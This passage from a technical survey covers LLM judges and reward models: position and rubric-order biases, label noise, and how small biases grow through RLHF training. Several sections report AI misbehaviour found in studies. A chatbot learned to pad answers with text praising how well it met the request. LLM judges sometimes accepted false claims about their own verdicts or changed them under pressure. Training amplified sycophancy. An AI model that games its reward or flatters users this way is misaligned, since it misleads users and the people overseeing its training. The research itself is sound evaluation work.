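| Faithfulness of Romanian answers (Creanga and Dinu) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 85% |

The rows from Wang and colleagues use probability-weighted results and the better prompt for each design.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that direct comparison helps on ordinary answers and amplifies bias on deceptive ones. But for the separate scores, they used the number the judge wrote on MT-Bench and the probability-weighted average on LLMBar. Part of the 17-point lead for direct comparison on MT-Bench may therefore come from rounding. Wang and colleagues, who weighted by probability, found a lead of only about four points for the same model, though they also dropped the pairs on which people disagreed.

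The disadvantage on deceptive answers shrinks with stronger judges, from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o. This is encouraging for current models, although Tripathi and colleagues did not see it shrink with size in the open models they tested.

Other comparisons are also mixed. *WebDevJudge* (2025), a test of judges on web development, reports that direct comparison consistently beat separate grading, even with ties excluded. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two methods in agreement with people, whether the two replies answered the same hateful post (p = 0.073) or different ones (p = 0.188). With 100 pairs, the seven-point gap for Romanian answers could be due to chance, and Gemini 3 Pro showed a three-point gap in the opposite direction on the same task.

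Direct comparison also spreads models out more. In *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models propose hypotheses, 95% to 98% of the scores in scientific fields were 4 or higher out of 5. Direct comparison separated the same models by 345 to 490 rating points. The two methods ranked the models somewhat differently, with a Kendall's τ between 0.52 and 0.82 depending on the field. A wide spread doesn't show that the ranking is right, because a joint-input judge that strongly favors one model's style would also produce a wide spread.

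In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models scored two sets of answers separately. The scores differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, and neither set scored significantly higher. The same models named winners when they compared the answers directly, but those winners often changed when the researchers repeated the question. A forced choice can therefore produce a winner when the answers differ little or not at all. Landesberg's result doesn't contradict this, because the winners in that study matched an outside reference far more often than chance.

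#### Reading alone, then comparing

Jeong and colleagues examined 100 wrong pairwise verdicts on deceptive pairs. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the worse answer's faults but chose it anyway. The researchers responded with a hybrid method called PrePair, in which the model writes an analysis of each answer without seeing the other, then uses both analyses to compare the answers.

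On adversarial LLMBar, PrePair raised accuracy over direct comparison from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5 and from 49% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B, while GPT-4o barely changed. On MT-Bench, it made little difference for GPT-4o and lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by three points. Asking for a separate analysis of each answer within one shared prompt helped less for most models, so it seems to matter that the model analyzes each answer without seeing the other. A judge that sees both answers still makes the final decision, so PrePair doesn't give each response a separate score.

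### Order effects with only one response

Even when an LLM judge scores one response alone, the layout of its prompt can affect the score. Many prompts contain a rubric, a list describing what deserves a 1, a 2 and so on, so choosing a score resembles answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour certain positions in the list.

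In one study, six open models scored responses using a 5-point rubric listed in ten different orders. Five orders rotate the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the other five rotate its reverse. Each score appears twice in each position, so a judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions at close to equal rates.

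With the rubric in a fixed order, this bias applies to both responses in the same way, unlike a preference for the first or second response. Suppose a judge is choosing between a 4 and a 5, and listing the 5 last adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing it. Response A's chance of a 5 rises from 50% to 62%, and response B's rises from 88% to 92%. In this simple case the bias favours neither response and B stays ahead, but the scale is distorted, and the gap between their average scores shrinks from 0.38 to 0.30.

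Xu and colleagues' remedy, which they call balanced permutation, is to average the scores over all ten orders. Compared with ten readings in the usual order, it significantly improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never significantly reduced it. Averaging over ten random orders worked about as well. Where averaging helped, three orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit and five gave about 85%.

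Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. For most judges the bias was stronger on a 9-point scale than on a 5-point one, so a finer rubric meant to prevent ties may make it worse.

When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues reordered criteria such as coherence and relevance and found a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. In the largest case, moving a criterion changed its average score by 0.8 points out of 5.

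These changes can alter which response wins. With four candidates per prompt, averaging over rubric orders instead of using the usual order changed the top candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall slot preference, changed its top candidate on 21% to 38% of prompts. Ties may explain some of this, because a judge that reads the same order ten times at temperature 0 gives nearly the same whole number each time, so several candidates can easily share first place.

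Reward heads that output a number directly avoid this problem because their input contains no rubric. They can still learn from a rubric-based judge's labels.

### What training needs from a reward

Reward models don't always need accurate probabilities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that it is enough for the learned reward $\hat r$ to rank responses in the same order as the true reward $r$. They call this order consistency, which has nothing to do with the order on the screen. For any two responses it requires

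$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

Squeezing or stretching the rewards without changing their order is therefore harmless when a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is less safe in reinforcement learning, where the size of the gap between rewards affects how far the chatbot's probabilities move. In the ideal case, doubling every reward squares the factor by which training favours one response over another.

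The Bradley–Terry model computes a preference from the difference between two rewards, so swapping the responses always reverses the preference. Sun and colleagues show that a reward model doesn't need this structure. They instead train an ordinary classifier to predict from one response whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. The classifier learns how often that kind of response beats the responses it was compared with, so a style that was mostly compared with weak responses could get too high a reward.

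Their guarantee assumes that annotators pick the better response at least half the time, and more often as the reward gap between the responses grows. This assumption fails when a position term favours the first response by more than the reward gap, because an annotator who sees the worse response first will then usually pick it.

#### Training a judge not to prefer a slot

Developers can also train a joint-input judge to ignore order. In *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained judges by reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs with a known better response. They put both orders of a pair in the same training batch and, in one version, rewarded the judge only if it was right in both. They also trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs. It scored each response separately from 0 to 10 and was rewarded when the better response got the higher score.

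A judge's preference for the first or second response can shift during such training. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained a model to judge pairs of creative-writing responses together. They started with examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored the first response higher about 60% of the time. They kept only the pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders, but the model they trained on those pairs favoured the second response. During reinforcement learning on pairs in balanced order, its share of verdicts for the first response moved towards 50%.

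The average share of verdicts for each slot settled, but the share still varied between batches. Jia and colleagues reduced this variation by giving less weight to correct verdicts for whichever slot the judge was choosing too often in that batch. Even a perfect judge's share would vary somewhat unless both orders of every pair were in the same batch.

#### A reward that depends on the opponent

Jia and colleagues then used this judge to train a chatbot. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote a group of responses (16, for example), and the program picked one at random as the reference. Every response the judge scored above the reference earned +1, and the others earned −1.

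The same response can therefore earn opposite rewards, depending on the reference. If the judge ranks the 16 responses consistently, the eighth best earns +1 when the reference is one of the eight worse responses and −1 when it is one of the seven better ones. Averaged over many random references, a response's reward reflects its win rate against the chatbot's other responses, so the standard rises as the chatbot improves. The program discards a prompt when nearly all the responses beat the reference or nearly all lose to it. With a consistent judge, that happens when the reference is among roughly the three best or three worst.

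Munos and colleagues valued joint-input models for depending less on sampling, but this advantage applies only to the preference model. If training needs a reward for a single response, someone still has to choose the opponents it is compared against.

The joint-input judge was less accurate than Alibaba's own pointwise reward model, which had far more training data. On a creative writing test, the judge agreed with the human label in 57.5% of pairs, compared with 64.7% for the pointwise model. Yet the chatbot trained with the joint-input judge scored higher on the company's writing test, at 3.84 against 2.83. The chatbot trained with the pointwise model wrote longer responses, averaging 1,872 units of length against 1,292, and added much more text explaining how well it met the request. Some of its early outputs turned into gibberish.

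This seems to conflict with the finding that absolute scoring is less affected by style. But Tripathi and colleagues made a single edit to each answer, while Jia and colleagues trained a chatbot to maximize reward over a whole training run. The pointwise and joint-input chatbots also had different training algorithms, so we can't tell whether the joint-input design prevented the problem. When training started from a chatbot that had already been trained to follow instructions, human evaluators preferred the joint-input result on 28 prompts and the pointwise result on 18, with 120 ties. That difference could easily be due to chance.

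### Context that reaches the reward through the labels

Whitehouse and colleagues built their pairs so that they knew in advance which response was worse. The worse response was a wrong answer for maths problems and, for ordinary requests, a language model's answer to an altered version of the request. The order on the screen could not affect these labels, but a judge might learn to recognise answers to altered requests instead of bad answers in general.

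Most preference labels come from people or LLM judges who read both responses together. A pointwise head trained on these labels scores each response separately, but it can still learn the effects of context from the labels. Suppose a joint-input judge adds 0.8 to the log-odds of a confident answer when the other answer is plain, and adds nothing when both have the same tone. A pointwise head can fit this pattern exactly by giving every confident answer 0.8 more reward, but it then gives that bonus even when there is no plain answer to compare with.

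## When context effects act as label noise and when they bias the reward

Suppose responses A and B are equally good and a judge has a position term b of 1, so whichever response comes first wins 73% of the time. If each response comes first in half of the comparisons, A wins 50% of them, and a Bradley–Terry fit correctly gives both responses the same reward. Order affects every label, but its effects cancel across the comparisons, so it acts as noise.

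If A instead comes first in 80% of the comparisons, it wins

$$0.8 \times 0.73 + 0.2 \times 0.27 = 0.64$$

of them. The fit now gives A a reward 0.57 higher than B's, although the two are equal. Collecting more labels doesn't help. With 100 labels, the 95% range for the gap runs from about 0.16 to 0.98, and with 10,000 it runs from 0.53 to 0.61, so the extra data only make the fit more certain of a gap that doesn't exist. Ideal training at a strength of 10, the setting used earlier, would then make A about 300 times as probable relative to B as it was before.

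### A random order can still reverse a ranking

Randomising the order puts each response first about as often as second, but it shrinks narrow reward gaps by a larger proportion than wide ones. With b = 2, as before, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.45 and a gap of 2.9 to 1.75.

This matters when some responses are compared only indirectly, through other responses. Suppose A's true reward is 3 above C's, but the judge never compares the two directly. It compares A with X, X with Y and Y with C, and the true gap in each pair is 1. B's true reward is 2.9 above C's, and the judge compares B with C directly.

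| Response | True lead over C | Link to C | Fitted lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Three steps of 1 | 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 |
| B | 2.9 | One step of 2.9 | 1.75 |

The fit ranks B above A, and would do so even if B were 0.5 worse than A. The comparisons form no loop, so the scores match every averaged label and the cycle test detects no problem.

Comparing every pair equally often prevents this reversal, because the fit then ranks responses by average win rate. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study companies that enter several copies of one model on a leaderboard. They warn that the fit may not rank by average win rate when some pairs have more votes than others.

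Average win rates rank the responses correctly here because a wider true gap always means a higher chance of winning, even after averaging over both presentation orders. A is better than B, so it beats X, Y and C more often than B does, and beats B more than half the time. With all ten pairs compared equally often, A wins 68.1% of its comparisons and B wins 66.7%. This puts A back in first place, although the gaps are still too small.

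The reversal needs a strong slot preference and wide gaps. With GPT-4o-mini's b of −1.14 on SummEval, B would overtake A only if the gap between them were less than about 0.26. With the b of −0.13 estimated for human annotators, averaging removes less than 1% of any gap. Close competitors are also fairly safe, because small gaps all shrink by nearly the same proportion and still add up along a chain. Hays and colleagues report that Arena's top model beat the 20th 58% of the time in early 2026, a gap of only 0.32. Reward-model data are more exposed when an LLM judge with a strong slot preference labels them, because they mix obvious pairs with close ones and are not designed to compare every kind of response with every other kind equally often.

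### What random flips do to a reward model

The simplest kind of label noise reverses a random share ρ of the labels. A response that would win with probability $p$ then wins with probability

$$\tfrac12 + (1-2\rho)\,(p - \tfrac12)$$

If 30% of labels are flipped at random, an 80% win rate becomes 62%. The better response still wins more often, but its reward lead falls from 1.39 to 0.49. With enough data, random flips below 50% therefore make the model less confident without changing which response it prefers in each pair.

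Trained reward models behave roughly this way. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, held steady until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels, while the predicted probabilities gathered around 50%. This slightly overstates how steady accuracy was. At 30% flips, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept 89% to 95% of their best accuracy, but Llama 2 7B kept only 79% on one dataset and 85% on another.

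*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, which is milder than flipping them because a random label is sometimes right. The reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%. Its score came close to the 0.5 expected from guessing only when all the labels were random, at 0.532.

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can fall only slightly even when much of the signal is lost. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs, and trained two reward models: DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma 2, with 2 billion. Wu measured both accuracy and the reward margin, which is the average amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one on test pairs. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by 0.9 percentage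 points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. But DeBERTa's margin had already halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped, while Gemma's halved at 32.6%.

By the formula above, random flips should halve a narrow gap at a flip rate of 25% and a wide gap at a lower rate. DeBERTa's figure is consistent with this, but Gemma's is higher than an ideal fit would allow. Both figures are approximate because Wu estimated them by drawing an S-shaped curve through results at five flip rates.

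Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose between answers. For each of 200 prompts, a chatbot wrote 64 candidates, the reward model picked one, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded the choice. Picking with the clean model raised the grade by 0.335 over a random choice, though a clean model also did the grading, which favors this result. Picking with the model trained on 50% flipped labels gave no improvement. Every damaged model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This rise is no evidence that the answers were improving, because the highest of 64 scores is always at least as high as the highest of the first eight.

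The flips also made the scores depend more on length, even though they favoured neither long nor short responses. The correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.29 with 30% flipped. At 50%, the labels contained no information about which response was better, yet the rank correlation with length was 0.39. This is probably because the network already tended to score longer responses higher, and that tendency mattered more as the labels became less informative. Neutral label noise can therefore still leave a real network with a biased reward.

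### Whether anyone would notice a wrong label

In another experiment, Wu tested whether people notice when a system misreports their choice. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, they saw the selected answer alone on the next page and were asked to justify their choice. On four trials each, they instead saw the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

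The workers objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of their swaps. One worker had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the worker praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

The workers clicked on the answer they wanted, and the experiment changed only what they saw afterwards, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. By Wu's classification, only 42 justifications described the substituted answer, while 69 described the one the worker had originally chosen and 71 were too vague to match to either. The experiment does suggest that written justifications are a poor safeguard against recording errors. Wu mentions a real one, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that changed the preferred response in nearly half of its examples and took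 months to find by hand. Annotation platforms that keep both answers on the screen might catch more mistakes.

More direct evidence that the labels are unstable is that the workers agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels on only 56% of pairs.

Wu put a similar test to 15 LLM judges. Each judge compared two answers and explained its choice. Wu then replied calmly, as if the judge had chosen the other answer, and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. When the first reply contained a choice without reasons, four judges became significantly more likely to accept the claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six judges still corrected the false claim almost every time.

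Open pressure changed judges' choices much more often than a false statement did. When the message correctly reported the judge's choice but called the other answer much better and asked the judge to reconsider, the median judge switched to the other answer in 91% of trials. (This figure covers 13 of the 15 judges, because a coding error mixed the two conditions for the other two.) A pipeline that asks a judge to review its own verdict could therefore change the label by hinting at the desired answer.

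### Flips on close pairs

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the widest reward margins or those with the narrowest. Flipping the wide-margin pairs left the reward signal largely intact in both models, but flipping the narrow-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa disagreed with its clean version on 40% of test pairs after the narrow-margin flips, compared with 23% after the wide-margin flips. Flipping 30% of labels at random gave 20% disagreement, which rose to 44% when half the labels were flipped at random.

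Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most of what a reward model learns. The training formula gives this some support, because a label changes the scores in proportion to how badly the model predicted it. If the model already scores the right response 3 points higher, a correct label has a weight of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 when the scores are equal.

But a *flipped* label on the wide pair has a weight of 0.95. By this reasoning, flips on wide pairs should do more damage, which also follows from Brocai and Becker's argument about swap inconsistency. The usual theory doesn't predict Wu's result. The result appeared in both models, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but it needs replication on other datasets.

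Order effects also fall mostly on close pairs. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open judges on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with known correct answers. The judges ran without randomness. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the responses changed 19 to 47 of them, depending on the judge. In the main test of 534 pairs, the first verdict was correct for 60% to 69% of the pairs where the swap left the verdict unchanged, and for 47% to 51% of the pairs where it changed the verdict.

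On an order-sensitive pair, the two presentation orders produce opposite winners, and exactly one of them is right. A single label collected in a random order is therefore correct half the time.

Wu reversed every label in the closest 30% of pairs, whereas a random order would make about half the labels on order-sensitive pairs wrong, so Wu's result probably overstates the harm from an order effect in randomised data. A fixed order could come closer to Wu's result if the worse response usually occupied the slot the judge favours.

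Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments, so it would help to know in advance which pairs need it. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. Given one pair whose verdict would flip when the order was swapped and one whose verdict wouldn't, the classifier rated the first as riskier 62% to 85% of the time. They didn't test how many judgments this would save.

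None of these studies trains reward models on the same pairs with labels from a fixed order, a random order and both orders, and compares the resulting chatbots. Xu and colleagues, who showed that changing the rubric order often changes the top candidate, also leave the effect on training to future research. The experiment would need only one set of judgments, collected in both orders. Researchers could build all three training sets from those judgments, so the reward models would differ only in the presentation order used for their labels.

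### A small shift that recurs

A context effect that is tiny on every pair can still bias the reward if it repeatedly favours the same kind of response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this idea to the condition annotators are in while they work. They suspect that people strained by long exposure to distressing material come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no data from annotators, so their numbers are illustrative.

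Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels and, in those labels, raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points. The average shift across all labels is 3 points. If two responses would otherwise each win half the time, the comforting one now wins 53% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.12 under the Bradley–Terry model.

If strain made annotators careless, their mistakes would go in both directions and mostly average out. But if strain makes them favour comforting responses, the same 0.12 recurs across pairs in which only one response is comforting. The reward model can then fit the labels by adding 0.12 to the reward of every comforting response. This can happen even if annotators don't influence one another.

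Shared working conditions make the shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within the same group. These annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The shift is still 3 points, but the standard error on the win rate rises from 1.6 points to 7.2, so the shift would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

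Training can then amplify the small reward. At a strength of 10, a reward gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of a comforting response by about 3.3. If 20% of the chatbot's responses were comforting before training and the rewards are otherwise equal, 45% are comforting afterwards.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general formula. Let $p$ be the share of responses with some feature before training. Ideal training changes that share by

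$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of e raised to the strength times the reward, for responses with and without the feature, and $Z$ is the average over all responses. The feature spreads whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that a rare feature has little room to grow at first: a starting share of 1% would rise only to about 3% in the example. And because the averages are of exponentials, a few responses with very high rewards can make a feature spread under strong training even if responses with it score lower on average.

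Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. In their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and the direction of the gap predicted whether training made the chatbot more or less sycophantic. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the same mechanism applies when an LLM judge supplies the labels, since the judge may also consistently prefer one style.

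Methods for handling noisy labels can backfire when the errors are systematic. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF after flipping labels either at random or by length, with the length-based flips favoring shorter responses. At length-based flip rates of 20% or more, Dr.DPO, a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels, did worse than ordinary DPO.

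### A test for any context effect

Whether a context effect acts as noise or biases the reward depends first on whether it is independent of the response. It is independent if the advantage stays with the slot when two responses swap positions. If the advantage moves with the text, as a bonus for length or comfort does, reordering the slots won't remove it, and the fitted reward will include it.

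An effect of the setting can still create a false gap in reward unless the design is balanced, meaning that every kind of response gets the favourable setting as often as its rivals do. Two chatbots might each come first half the time while long answers come first 80% of the time. If raters favour the first answer, the reward model would then learn a preference for length. Counting can reveal an imbalance only in features that someone thought to count, but choosing the order by coin flip balances every feature on average.

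Finally, the effect should be equally strong across pairs. Suppose A's true reward is 1 above C's and B's is 0.8 above C's. The order is random and the judge compares every pair equally often, but b is 2 in comparisons with A and 0 between B and C. This could happen if A is long and the judge relies on position when it can't keep track of the text.

| Response | Wins against C | Wins against the other | Average |
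|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 52% | 56.6% |
| B | 69% | 48% | 58.4% |

B ranks first, although A is better and the slots are perfectly balanced. The order effect never favours A or B directly, but it reduces A's measured lead over C more than it reduces B's.

If a context effect meets all three conditions and the judge compares every pair equally often, the fitted rewards stay in the right order and only the gaps between them shrink. Real labels probably often fail the third condition. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, while most methods for handling noise assume a uniform error rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates each pair's chance of error from the prompt and the two responses. Such estimates depend on assumptions that can't be checked with ordinary preference labels.

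The test is most useful before anyone collects labels, when developers can still change the design. In the earlier example, the judge sees a prior score for revisions but not for first drafts. The effect of the score may not depend on the text, but the design still fails the test because it is unbalanced.
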